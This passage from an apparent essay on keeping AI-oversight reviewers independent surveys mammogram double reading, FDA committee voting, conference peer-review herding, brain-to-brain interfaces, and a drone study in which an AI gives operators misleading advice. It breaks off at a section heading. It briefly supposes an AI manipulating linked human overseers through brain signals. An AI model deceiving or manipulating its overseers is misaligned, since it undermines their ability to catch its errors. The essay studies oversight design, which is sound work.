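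Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, is a better guide. Any cancer that came to light in the three years after screening counted as a miss. Sensitivity was 82.6% with sighted readers and 82.4% with blinded ones. These figures rest on nearly 12,000 cancers, so a true difference of more than about two percentage points is unlikely if the centres were otherwise alike.

Second readers who could see the first reader's decision may not have been copying it. Only six centres used both arrangements to any extent, so the comparison is largely between centres that always blinded the second reader and centres that never did. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to copy. Perhaps the centres that used blinding had more experienced staff or served different women. First readers may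 also judge differently when they know that a colleague will see their decision. Blinding was also associated with a lower recall rate among the 179,573 women screened at the six centres that used both arrangements, so differences between centres probably don't explain the whole result.

### Why the Dutch result was different

*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) covers 87,487 screenings from a programme in the south of the Netherlands that switched between blinded and non-blinded reading every month. Because the same programme used both arrangements, lasting differences between centres can't easily explain the higher sensitivity of blinded reading.

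| | England, sighted | England, blinded | Netherlands, sighted | Netherlands, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82.6% | 82.4% | 75.5% | 83.1% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 20.6% | 22.1% | 23% | 22% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

In the Netherlands, blinding raised sensitivity by 7.6 percentage points and also raised the recall rate, whereas in England the recall rate was lower with blinding. Much of the difference probably comes from what happened when two readers disagreed. The Dutch programme had no arbitration during the study and recalled every woman either reader flagged.

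Under that rule, a second reader who copies a recall changes nothing, because the first reader's flag is already enough. Copying can affect the outcome only when the first reader cleared the woman. The lower recall rate in the sighted months therefore suggests that second readers dropped some of their own flags after seeing a colleague's "clear", and that some of those flags were right.

Dutch readers followed a "clear", but English readers apparently did not. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that a lone flag had different consequences. In the Dutch programme it sent a woman to hospital, whereas in England it only made a colleague look again, so an English reader had less reason to hold back from flagging.

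Arbitration also affects how much an extra flag helps. The Dutch team later asked third readers to rule on the disputed cases. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that sensitivity would then have been 76% with blinded reading and 72.7% with sighted reading. The third readers overruled some correct flags, which lowered sensitivity more for blinded reading than for sighted reading. The advantage of blinding shrank from 7.6 points to 3.3, which is too small to be sure of in a study of that size. As with the shop's majority vote, a group's final decision can miss a fault that a member caught.

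For every 1,000 women, blinded reading found 0.9 more cancers but led to 4.4 more recalls, or about five more recalls for each additional cancer. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* (2015) also reports that more women had biopsies that turned out to be benign. Klompenhouwer and colleagues still recommend blinding.

Even blinded readers are far from independent. In the series of 99,013 screenings, first readers found 616 cancers and blinded second readers found another 82. If blinded reading caught 83% of all cancers, as it did in the earlier Dutch study, there were about 840 in total. First readers would then have caught 73% of them and missed about 224. The second readers caught 82 of those 224, or 37%, whereas equally skilled readers whose misses were independent would have caught 73%. The estimate is rough because it combines two studies, but the gap is large. This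 is probably because some tumours are too small or faint for almost anyone to see and others appear only after the screening, and blinding doesn't help readers find either kind.

### Drug committees that stopped voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts about medicines and devices that are hard to evaluate. Until mid-2007, committee members voted aloud in turn, usually giving their reasons. Since August 2007, they have voted at the same time, at first mostly by raising hands and later with electronic buttons, and have explained their votes afterwards. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) cites the risk of "momentum", in which early votes sway later ones, as a reason for voting simultaneously. Laboratory experiments on answering in turn suggest that this worry was reasonable.

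*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined 563 meetings held from 1999 to 2016, at which committees voted on 1,091 questions. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change. When the analysis allowed for other causes, such as differences in the products, questions and committee members, the estimated fall was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

An obvious explanation is that members could no longer copy each other. The paper argues that the change also affected the discussion before the vote. Members who expect to hear several colleagues vote first can wait and learn from them without any effort, but when everyone votes at once, they must ask questions beforehand.

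To test this, the researchers measured how widely each discussion ranged. They used software to represent every word in a transcript as a point in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together, and calculated the volume the points occupied. By this measure, discussions ranged more widely after 2007, and votes that followed wider discussions were less often unanimous.

They then split the effect of the new rule in two. Overall, the rule lowered the log-odds of a unanimous vote (the logarithm of the chance of unanimity divided by the chance of dissent) by about 0.52. Of this, 0.273 ran through wider discussion and 0.247 did not, so wider discussion accounted for

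0.273 / (0.273 + 0.247) = 52.5%

of the fall. The transcripts also show changes in how members behaved. The share of questions that they addressed to a named colleague rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and they divided the speaking time more equally.

This is good evidence that discussions changed, but it doesn't show that copying was unimportant. The remaining 0.247 is so uncertain that it is compatible with zero and also with a good deal of copying. Nobody assigned committees to have wide or narrow discussions, so a difficult drug could have caused both a wide discussion and a split vote.

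There is also a more direct explanation for the wider discussions. In guidance published in 2008, FDA told committee chairs to encourage a "robust discussion" before the vote and to seek the views of all members. If chairs followed this advice, it may have widened the discussions, rather than the voting rule. A review team could adopt both practices, but simultaneous voting alone may not make people ask each other more questions.

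### Whether the committees made better decisions

The same paper followed 215 drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. It counted how many the manufacturer or the FDA later took off the market because they were unsafe or ineffective. It also counted boxed warnings, the most serious kind the FDA requires on a label.

| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted at once |
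|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug with a boxed warning received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter. But the newer drugs had been on sale for less time, so problems had less chance to emerge. When the researchers allowed for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. Withdrawals were too rare to support a firm conclusion. The figures also leave out good drugs that a committee wrongly rejected, because such drugs rarely reach the market, so nobody finds out how they would have done.

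### How many votes were copied

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, tried to measure copying directly, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. They define a herd vote as one that a member would have cast the other way if they had ignored the earlier votes. No record exists of what the member would have done, so Newham and Midjord built a model in which some members rely only on their own assessment, while others also consider the votes they have heard. The model uses simultaneous votes to estimate how accurate members are when they can't copy. It then estimates how much copying took place from the exact order of yeses and noes in the sequential votes.

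They estimate that about half of the members were open to influence but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, or about one vote per question in a committee of eleven. The share of herd votes is much lower because the earlier votes usually agreed with the member's own assessment. Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones (55% compared with 38%).

Even one copied vote per question can greatly increase apparent agreement. In simulations where a drug was equally likely to deserve a yes or a no, committees were unanimous 9% of the time when members voted simultaneously and 25% of the time when they voted in turn. Newham and Midjord found that copying could lead members towards the right answer as well as the wrong one. Runs of wrong votes were rare, but they were the reason simultaneous voting did better in the model.

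The finding about wider discussions casts some doubt on the 9% estimate. The model assumes that members formed their opinions in the same way under both rules, apart from copying. If narrower discussions before 2007 left members thinking alike before anyone voted, the model may have counted some of that similarity as copying.

Transcripts of FDA advisory committee meetings occasionally contain evidence that members copied one another. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) quotes a member who in 2003 thought the right answer to a safety question was "no", with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", on condition that the company did follow-up studies.

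### What else changed in 2007

A comparison of committees before and after 2007 cannot separate the voting rule's effect from that of other changes at about the same time. The painkiller Vioxx had left the market in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of being too close to drug companies. The FDA also tightened its rules on experts with financial conflicts of interest. The drop in unanimity reported in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* persisted when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the change, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. These checks make slow trends a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out an effect from another reform in the same year.

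Urfalino and Costa point out that the FDA had changed two things about the vote. Members stopped voting one after another, and they stopped attaching spoken remarks to their votes. Those remarks could change what a vote meant. In February 2005, a committee voted 17 to 15 in favour of letting Vioxx return to the market. Four of the 17 had said yes only on conditions such as a lower dose or use only in children. If the chair had counted those four separately, there would have been 13 votes in favour and 15 against. A silent yes or no removes this ambiguity, so ending the remarks would have affected the results even if no member had ever copied another.

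They also found a smaller effect than the later research did. They compared 38 votes from the last two and a half years of the old system with 83 from the first two and a half years of the new one. The share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36%, while the share with a majority of at least 75% but short of unanimity rose from 24% to 35%. The combined share rose only from 69% to 71%. Committees still mostly agreed, but more often with one or two dissenters. This extra dissent makes little difference to a majority verdict, but it could greatly affect how many errors a review team catches.

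Seating seems to have mattered even when members voted simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analysed votes on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 in which at least one member dissented. Seats determined the order in which members spoke, and those who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. This held both when members voted in turn and when they voted simultaneously, as this panel evidently did at times before 2007. If copying earlier votes were the only influence, late voters should have been in the minority less often. But the study left out unanimous votes, where copying would have been most complete. The result still suggests that changing how a group votes leaves some effects of speaking order in place.

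Using meetings from 2007 to 2020, Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimated that halving or eliminating deliberation time would generally make committees considerably less likely to make the right recommendation. In their model, however, members learn only from the answers that FDA staff and the drug company give in public, and have no private knowledge to contribute. The result therefore supports giving reviewers time to question the people who know the product, but doesn't show how much reviewers learn from one another.

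### A randomised trial in peer review

*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment run during the peer review that the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning used to choose its papers. Each paper typically has three or four reviewers, who first write separate reviews and give scores from one to six. They then read each other's reviews and the paper authors' response, and discuss the paper online. Senior reviewers make the final decision.

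The trial tested whether the person who opens the discussion pulls the decision towards their own view. Stelmakh and colleagues chose 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed and divided them at random into two groups. For 755 papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Without the second request, the groups would also have differed in who took part. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

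| | Most positive reviewer asked to start | Most negative reviewer asked to start |
|---|---|---|
| Average first score from the reviewer who actually started | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Average change in all reviewers' scores | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The conference accepted slightly fewer papers from the first group, in which a supporter was asked to start the discussion, than from the other group. It would have accepted more from the first group if reviewers had followed whoever spoke first. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, with a margin of error from eight percentage points fewer to one point more, so any advantage from asking a supporter to start was probably tiny. The advantage when a supporter did start could be about twice as large, because the requests changed who opened the discussion in fewer than half of the cases.

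The trial is strong evidence about the order of speaking but much weaker evidence about contact in general. Every reviewer had already submitted a written opinion and could read the others' opinions before anyone spoke, so the first message added little new information. That may be why it had so little influence, which would support having reviewers answer alone first. But the trial had no group that skipped either the written opinions or the discussion.

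Reviewers did influence each other. In both groups, the scores for each paper moved closer together, and their standard deviation fell from 1.1 to 0.9. The average score barely changed. This resembles the Zurich estimation experiment, in which people converged without becoming much more accurate as a group. Nobody can say whether the peer reviewers became more accurate, because there is no agreed right answer about which papers a conference should accept.

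Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which Hofer and colleagues had pairs of reviewers judge the quality of hospital patients' care and then discuss it. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more often with each other, but not with reviewers in other pairs who had judged the same care. If discussion had brought reviewers closer to the truth, different pairs should also have moved closer to one another. The shop could run the same check without knowing the right answers by having two separate pairs discuss the same changes.

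### Real work compared with laboratory tasks

Field records can reveal effects that an experimenter would not think to allow for. Laboratory studies of voting usually fix what people can say before they vote, so they can't show whether the voting rule changes the discussion. Most experiments also have no arbitrator, although arbitration may explain much of the difference between the English and Dutch screening results.

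Real errors are also much rarer than laboratory ones. In the urn experiments, either answer was equally likely, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred had a cancer that screening found. A reader who cleared everyone would be right more than 98% of the time. Overseers of a fairly reliable AI system also see few errors, which makes it easy to approve out of habit and hard to learn from mistakes.

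Experimenters can record what each person thought before any contact. A sighted second reader in a screening centre never writes down what they would have decided alone, so researchers have to infer copying from differences between large groups. Experimenters also know the right answers, whereas screening records show a missed cancer only when it later comes to light. The Dutch study combined some of the advantages of experiments and screening records by alternating sighted and blind reading in a working programme. An AI company could do the same with its reviewers, and could plant known faults so that it would not have to wait years for the answers.

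How far these results apply to a particular team depends partly on what its members could learn from each other. Two mammogram readers have similar training and look at the same images, so seeing a colleague's decision gives the second reader no new evidence, and hiding it loses little information. A drug committee may include doctors, statisticians and patients' representatives, who know different things, and keeping them apart would waste much of that knowledge. The shop's team is more like the committee when Ingrid's experience of banking matters, and more like the two readers when all three are checking the same lines of code for the same kind of mistake.

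## Brain-to-brain interface trials

Some writers on AI safety hope that brain interfaces will help people keep up with the AI systems they oversee. Most have in mind a link between one person and a machine. Burns's *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety* considers whether such a link could let people watch an AI in real time and intervene faster. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, collects arguments on both sides. One argument in favour is that a connected person might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice if the AI tries to hide part of it. *We have to Upgrade* calls brain interfaces one of the most underrepresented ways to work on AI safety.

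A few proposals would link people's brains to each other. TsviBT, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, suggests connecting two people's brains through many thousands of electrodes implanted in each. The link could carry more information than speech, with less delay, and perhaps some things that people can't put into words. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, which summarises a meeting of 16 researchers and specialists, lists brain-to-brain communication among AI researchers as a way to help them cooperate. A commenter on niplav's essay asks why nobody proposes wiring human brains together so that people can become superintelligent as a group.

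These three proposals are about solving problems together, but the argument also applies to oversight. If Ingrid feels uneasy about the retry code before she can say why, a brain-to-brain link might pass her unease to Karim while he is still reading the code.

The main objection from niplav is that a brain interface mostly speeds up what people can already do with a keyboard. If it makes an overseer twice as effective, an AI that becomes twice as capable cancels the gain. The interface would also help people who are making AI more capable, and an AI that could send signals into someone's brain might manipulate them. The AI that linked reviewers were checking could manipulate them this way if it gained access to the computer that carries their messages. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety* asks whether the technology will also leave regulators with more AI developers to police.

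Other doubts are practical. Participants at the 2023 workshop worried that the hardware would arrive too late, after AI had matched human abilities. TsviBT notes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, and doubts that linking two people would greatly improve their ability to solve philosophical problems. It may also be hard to say who is responsible for a linked group's decision. Lyreskog and Zohny argue that prominent theories of collective responsibility don't accurately describe the relationships these technologies create. If Karim approves a change because of a signal from Ruth's brain, the shop may not know whose approval it has.

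None of this settles whether linked reviewers would miss the same faults. Trials could settle it, but those so far have aimed to show that a signal can get from one brain to another at all.

### How the signal travels

The best-known trial with more than two people is BrainNet, which Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) ran at the University of Washington. It used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

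EEG can't read a thought such as "the block needs turning", so people answered by focusing on one of two flashing lights beside the screen. The "yes" light flashed 17 times a second and the "no" light 15 times a second. Focusing on a flashing light makes activity in the visual part of the brain rise and fall at the same rate. A computer compared the signal's strength at the two rates and moved a cursor towards the matching answer. Reading one answer took up to about ten seconds.

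The researchers delivered answers using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse. A strong enough pulse over the visual area of the brain makes a person see a flash of light that isn't there. The researchers first found a pulse strength for each person that produced a flash ten times in a row, and a lower strength that produced no flash ten times in a row. The stronger pulse meant "yes" and the weaker one meant "no".

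Each message therefore carried a single yes or no that the sender had deliberately chosen. It could not have carried a vague suspicion.

### What the BrainNet groups did

Fifteen people took part, in five groups of three. They sat in separate rooms and played a simplified version of Tetris, in which a falling block has to fill a gap at the bottom of the screen. In each group, two senders could see both the block and the gap, while a receiver controlled the block but could not see the gap.

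Each of the 16 trials went as follows.

1. Both senders decided whether the block needed turning and voted with the lights.
2. The receiver got the two votes as pulses, eight seconds apart for safety. A prompt on the screen showed which sender each pulse came from.
3. The receiver voted with the same kind of lights, and the computer turned the block or left it alone.
4. The block fell halfway. The senders saw the result and voted again, so they could ask the receiver to correct a mistake.
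5. The receiver got the new votes and made a final choice, and all three people saw whether the block had filled the gap.

The groups were right in 81.25% of trials on average, or 13 out of 16, when guessing would have given 50%.

Jiang and colleagues also wanted to know whether receivers could learn whom to trust. In each group, the software picked one sender at random and made that sender's messages wrong in ten of the 16 trials, in both rounds. To measure each sender's influence, they used mutual information, which compares how often two people's decisions occurred together with how often they would have done so by coincidence:

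mutual information = sum over r and s of p(r, s) × log₂[p(r, s) / (p(r) × p(s))].

Here r is the receiver's decision, s is the sender's, and p is how often each occurs. The result is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other and both answers are equally common.

The average was 0.336 for reliable senders and 0.051 for unreliable ones. If the answers were equally common, a receiver whose decision matched the sender's 83% of the time would score roughly 0.336. Small samples inflate this measure, probably by about 0.045 here according to the researchers, so the 0.051 may be almost entirely an artefact. The link between the receivers' decisions and those of the reliable senders also grew stronger during the session, while the link with the unreliable senders did not, so receivers evidently learned which senders to follow.

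Even so, the groups scored significantly lower than their reliable senders, though significantly higher than the unreliable ones. They averaged 0.83 on a scale that accounts for both misses and false alarms, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This is weak evidence against linking brains, because the design made it very hard for a group to do better. The unreliable sender's messages were wrong more often than right, and the receiver had no other information about the gap. In any one round, a receiver's best strategy was to follow the reliable sender. Receivers had to identify that sender by trial and error, and could also make mistakes when voting with the lights.

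### Why BrainNet did not test independence

In the shop, the trial would be like Karim having to approve or reject the payment change with his screen switched off. Ruth and Ingrid read the code, and he sees a flash if either votes to reject it. He may learn that Ingrid is the better judge, but he can't notice the double charge himself. The link can't take away his independent judgement because he starts with none.

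The two senders made their own judgements, but the link hardly exposed either sender to the other's. They saw the receiver's move but not each other's messages, so a sender could at most guess from the move how the other had voted. Each could also see the gap, so they had little reason to defer to anyone.

The errors were also artificial. The software inserted them into only one sender's messages, but the danger for a review team is that several people miss the same fault. A trial of independence needs participants who sometimes miss a fault in front of them, so that researchers can check whether contact makes them miss the same faults more often.

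BrainNet also had no comparison group that sent the same votes by keyboard, so its results can't show whether the brain link did anything that two buttons would not have. The receivers' success in learning whom to trust may not carry over to review work. They found out the right answer after every trial, about a minute after deciding, whereas reviewers may not learn for months, if ever, that they missed a fault.

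### Earlier and later trials

Jiang and colleagues describe three earlier systems that linked two people. In 2013, Rao and colleagues used EEG to read one person's intention to move and TMS to send it to the part of another person's brain that controls movement, so that the pair could complete a task. Stocco and colleagues had pairs play a version of Twenty Questions, in which the receiver chose questions on a touchscreen and the sender answered yes or no through the link. Grau and colleagues' system also used EEG and TMS, but without a back-and-forth exchange. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review of the field, credits Grau and colleagues' system with the first brain-to-brain communication over the internet.

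Researchers can implant electrodes in animals, which allows closer links between brains. Pais-Vieira and colleagues connected the brains of several rats, reading signals from the area that handles touch and sending signals back into it. The rats solved several computing problems, including one based on weather data from a local airport. But they didn't know what the problem was or that they were working together, so the experiment provides little evidence about colleagues who weigh each other's opinions. In another experiment, three monkeys jointly moved a virtual arm. That system combined readings from their brains but sent nothing back.

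More recent trials have mostly been about controlling another body. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* describes a system in which one person's EEG steered two mice. The person could give eight commands, such as turning both mice left or turning only one right, and electrodes in the mice's brains delivered the signals.

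In *Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch*, a person with severe paralysis in the arms used a brain implant to move other people's hands. While blindfolded, the participant could tell objects apart by softness through someone else's hand with 64% accuracy. The participant and a second partner, who also had limited use of an arm, succeeded in pouring from a bottle 94% of the time. The commands went to the partners' muscles, and in the pouring task also to the spinal cord, but not to their brains. These results matter for rehabilitation, but nobody in the trial had to judge whether another person was right.

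BrainNet's design is still the standard example of several people solving a problem together. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) uses it to illustrate the idea seven years later. Delivering a signal remains harder than reading one. Yin and Tu write in *Ultrasound Brain–Computer Interfaces for Transcranial Closed-Loop Neuromodulation* (2026) that most non-surgical interfaces are still mainly for reading and have little ability to target places deep in the brain. They see focused ultrasound as a possible way to reach those places.

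### Teams whose brain signals rise and fall together

A separate line of research measures inter-brain synchrony, the degree to which the brain signals of people who are together follow the same rhythm, without sending anything between their brains. If synchronised teams perform better, increasing synchrony among reviewers might help them catch errors.

*Inter-brain synchrony in teams predicts collective performance* (Reinero, Dikker and Van Bavel, 2020) is the largest of these studies to look at team performance. The researchers put 174 students into 44 groups, nearly all of four people, and fitted everyone with an EEG headset. Half the groups worked as teams, communicating by online chat. In the other half, people sat at the same table and did the same tasks at the same time, but worked alone and competed with each other. The tasks included remembering details of a photograph, unscrambling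 words, completing a sudoku and thinking of uses for a brick.

They measured synchrony by coherence, which at a given frequency is

coherence = |S₁₂| / √(S₁₁ × S₂₂).

S₁₁ and S₂₂ are the strengths of two people's signals, and S₁₂ measures how consistent the signals' relative timing is. Coherence is 1 if the relative timing never changes and close to 0 if it is random. The researchers averaged coherence over each group and compared it with the value from a rest period at the start.

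Synchrony was no higher in teams than among people working alone. Teams with higher synchrony tended to do better, but there was no such relation among people working alone. For each standard deviation increase in synchrony, teams did 0.20 standard deviations better relative to people working alone. How strongly members said they identified with their group did not predict performance. The relation disappeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the synchrony data, as it should if it was not produced by the analysis itself.

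The study closest to fault-finding is *Teams on the same wavelength perform better*, in which people searched a visual display alone or with a partner. Some pairs searched more efficiently and decided faster together, while others gained nothing. The pairs that gained more tended to have higher synchrony.

### Why synchrony is a poor guide to catching errors

Neither study shows that synchrony improved a team's performance, because neither varied synchrony to test its effect. Members who concentrate hard on the task may both perform well and have similar brain activity, and doing well may keep a team more engaged.

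It isn't clear what synchrony measures. *Social interactions between people of same and different generations shape longitudinal changes* (Cross, 2026) reports on 61 pairs who met six times to draw together. Over the six sessions, synchrony rose in pairs of young adults but fell in pairs of one older and one younger adult. *Tracking brain waves reveals a surprising twist in how different generations form* (Dolan, 2026) describes one interpretation, that synchrony reflects how hard two people are working to predict each other. That effort may fall as they get to know each other. If so, high synchrony could mean that two reviewers find each other hard to follow.

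The performance scores also leave out what matters most for a catch rate: whether a team finds more than its members would by working separately and pooling their answers, and whether members miss the same items. Reinero and colleagues compared teams with the average person working alone, but four people who never spoke might have matched a team by pooling their unscrambled words at the end.

Synchrony might even rise while the catch rate falls. Reviewers who read the same parts of a change at the same time receive the same input, which could make their brain activity more alike, but they cover less of the change than reviewers who divide it up. Likewise, if Ruth persuades the other two of something false, all three may react alike to the code and miss the fault.

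Developers are trying to raise synchrony directly. *NeuResonance* (2025) measures it in pairs and feeds it back to them through images, sound and vibration. A review team that adopted such a system, or that picked members for their high synchrony, could end up with people who look at the same things in the same way.

### A trial that would test the question

A better trial would give every reviewer their own view of the work. Researchers could plant known faults in some software changes, leave others without faults, and randomly assign groups of three reviewers to one of four conditions. Every group would get the same training, evidence and time, so any difference in how often reviewers missed the same faults would come from the contact between them.

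| Condition | What reviewers get from each other while reading | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nothing | How often misses coincide because of common sources alone |
| Verdicts on a screen | "Fault" or "no fault", with the colleague's name | Whether seeing a verdict makes misses coincide more |
| Brain link | The same verdicts, as a flash or no flash | Whether the route matters when the message is the same |
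| Discussion | Verdicts and reasons | Whether reasons prevent more misses than they spread |

Reviewers in the first two conditions should also wear the equipment and receive pulses that carry no message, because a coil against the head may distract people enough that they miss faults. The messages should arrive while reviewers are still reading. If they came only afterwards, the trial could show whether reviewers change their verdicts but not whether they search less carefully.

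Researchers could also use false messages like BrainNet's to distinguish copying from cases in which Ruth and Karim both found a fault hard to see. For a random sample of changes, the computer could send Karim the opposite of Ruth's real verdict. If he missed more faults when the message was "no fault", the message must have been the cause, since chance alone decided which one he got.

The experiment would have to be much larger than BrainNet, in which five groups completed 80 trials in total. Suppose two reviewers without contact both miss the same 4% of faults, and a link doubles this to 8%. Researchers would need roughly 550 faulty changes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if the same reviewers or faults appeared repeatedly. This would be possible with existing equipment, but laborious at BrainNet's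 speed of about one yes or no every ten seconds.

Jiang and colleagues hope that stimulating other parts of the brain will one day deliver complex information such as concepts. In BrainNet, receivers knew from an on-screen prompt where each flash came from, but a concept or a feeling of unease might arrive without a label. Researchers testing a link that carries more than a verdict should therefore also ask reviewers, after each flag, whether the suspicion was their own, and check the answers against the record of what the link sent.

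## Trials that pool brain signals from people who do not communicate

In a collaborative brain-computer interface, each person judges a case alone while a computer records their brain activity with EEG. The system uses everyone's recordings to help combine their judgements into a group verdict. Unlike BrainNet, it sends nothing from one person to another.

*Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes several ways to combine the recordings. A system can average the raw signals, or it can feed features of everyone's signals into one classifier (a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories). It can also train a separate classifier for each person and combine their outputs by vote, which often works best. Wang and Jung (2011) had already compared three methods in *A Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Improving Human Performance*, using recordings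 from 20 people planning movements.

Some systems use people's brain signals without their answers. Solon, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Human Interest Detection in Complex and Dynamic Settings*, showed 16 people a video of a drive through a virtual town in which men and tables suddenly appeared. For each frame, the system averaged the viewers' brain responses and ignored the buttons they pressed. With all 16 viewers, a frame that contained a man or table had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a frame that did not. The chance was 77% when fog covered the scene.

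### How brain activity can weight a vote

Riccardo Poli, Caterina Cinel and Davide Valeriani of the University of Essex developed a method that keeps people's answers. They first record each person's EEG during trials with known answers, and a classifier learns how the person's brain activity differs between right and wrong decisions. On a new trial, the person answers as usual and the classifier estimates how likely that answer is to be right. The group's verdict is the sign of

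w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ,

where d is +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and w is the weight the classifier gives that person's answer.

Suppose Ruth and Karim approve the payment change, and the classifier gives their answers a 55% and a 60% chance of being right. Ingrid rejects the change, and her answer gets 90%. Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017), in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, used the estimated probability itself as the weight of each vote. Under that rule, the team approves the change by 1.15 to 0.90. One dissenter can never outvote two colleagues under this rule if every estimate is at least 50%.

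Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* that the best weight for an answer is log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the chance that the answer is right. Ruth's weight is then 0.20, Karim's is 0.41 and Ingrid's is 2.20, so the team rejects the change. But this formula is optimal only if the estimates of c are accurate and the answers are independent given the truth. Meyen and colleagues note that radiologists who all look at one X-ray do not meet the second condition.

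If all three reviewers approve the change, no set of positive weights can produce a rejection. This weighting can preserve a flag that a majority would have overruled, but it can't increase the share of errors that at least one reviewer flags.

### What the early trials found

Poli, Valeriani and Cinel (2014), in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, briefly showed ten people two sets of three shapes and asked whether the sets were identical. Individuals were wrong 12.5% of the time on average. A majority vote of all ten was wrong 3.79% of the time, and a vote weighted by EEG was wrong 2.67% of the time.

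There were only 224 trials, so the group of ten made about 8.5 errors when deciding by majority vote (counting a coin toss as half an error) and six when using EEG. Weighting votes by how quickly people answered, which needs no EEG, gave seven errors. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. In groups of nine, which cannot tie, the error rate fell only from 3.79% to 3.52%. Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021), in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, found the same pattern when people had to tell helmets from caps in military-style videos. Pairs gained most, because a pair ties whenever its members disagree.

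Valeriani and colleagues also tested the effect of contact. People saw an Arctic scene for a quarter of a second and decided whether there was a polar bear among the penguins. Ten people worked alone and were wrong 22.6% of the time. Seven pairs did the same task in separate rooms. After each answer, they saw their partner's answer and stated confidence, and could revise their own. Even their first answers were wrong 33.7% of the time, and revising did not help. The pairs also got worse during the session, while people working alone improved.

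In the pairs, stated confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers. An estimate from EEG and response times still differed between them, which suggests that contact had distorted what people reported more than what the equipment measured. But each condition used different people, and only 14 people worked in pairs. Only a quarter of the scenes contained a bear, so someone who always answered "no bear" would have been wrong 25% of the time, less often than the average member of a pair. The result is weak evidence of how much harm contact does, but it is a reason to test contact in a larger trial.

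### A drone team with a misleading AI

In these trials, people made mistakes because the pictures were hard to see. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) added an AI that gave every operator the same wrong advice. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched the view from a drone flying over a landscape. When an object appeared, a coloured marker was placed over it, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The operators knew that the AI could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. They had 2.5 seconds to press a button, and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

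The results below come from the half of the blocks in which the researchers cut the light by 50% to make the task harder. Each operator did the task alone, and the researchers later combined the operators' recordings into every possible team of two, four, six and eight.

The brain-weighted vote went further than the Essex method by replacing each member's answer with a classifier's prediction, weighted by the classifier's confidence. The result could therefore differ from an answer that every member had given. The classifier used EEG recorded around the moment the marker appeared.

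| How a team of eight decides | Right when the AI was wrong | Right across all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Brain-weighted vote | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Stated confidence and brain signals combined | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Best individual in the team | 82.6% | 91.0% |

When the AI was right, the majority was right 99.0% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the majority was right less than half the time, and larger teams did slightly worse than small ones. The average operator was right in only 43.5% of those cases, and adding voters doesn't help when average accuracy is below 50%.

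The operators' errors coincided although none of them had any contact with the others. The published scores imply that the AI was wrong in about 17% of trials. Operators then erred 56.5% of the time, compared with about 7% when it was right. Even if two operators' errors were independent within each kind of trial, both would be wrong in

0.171 × 0.565² + 0.829 × 0.071² ≈ 5.9%

of all trials. Fully independent operators with the same overall error rate of 15.5% would both be wrong in 2.4%. This is Eckhardt and Lee's variation in difficulty again, except that here the AI made some cases hard for everyone.

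### How far to trust the 68.3%

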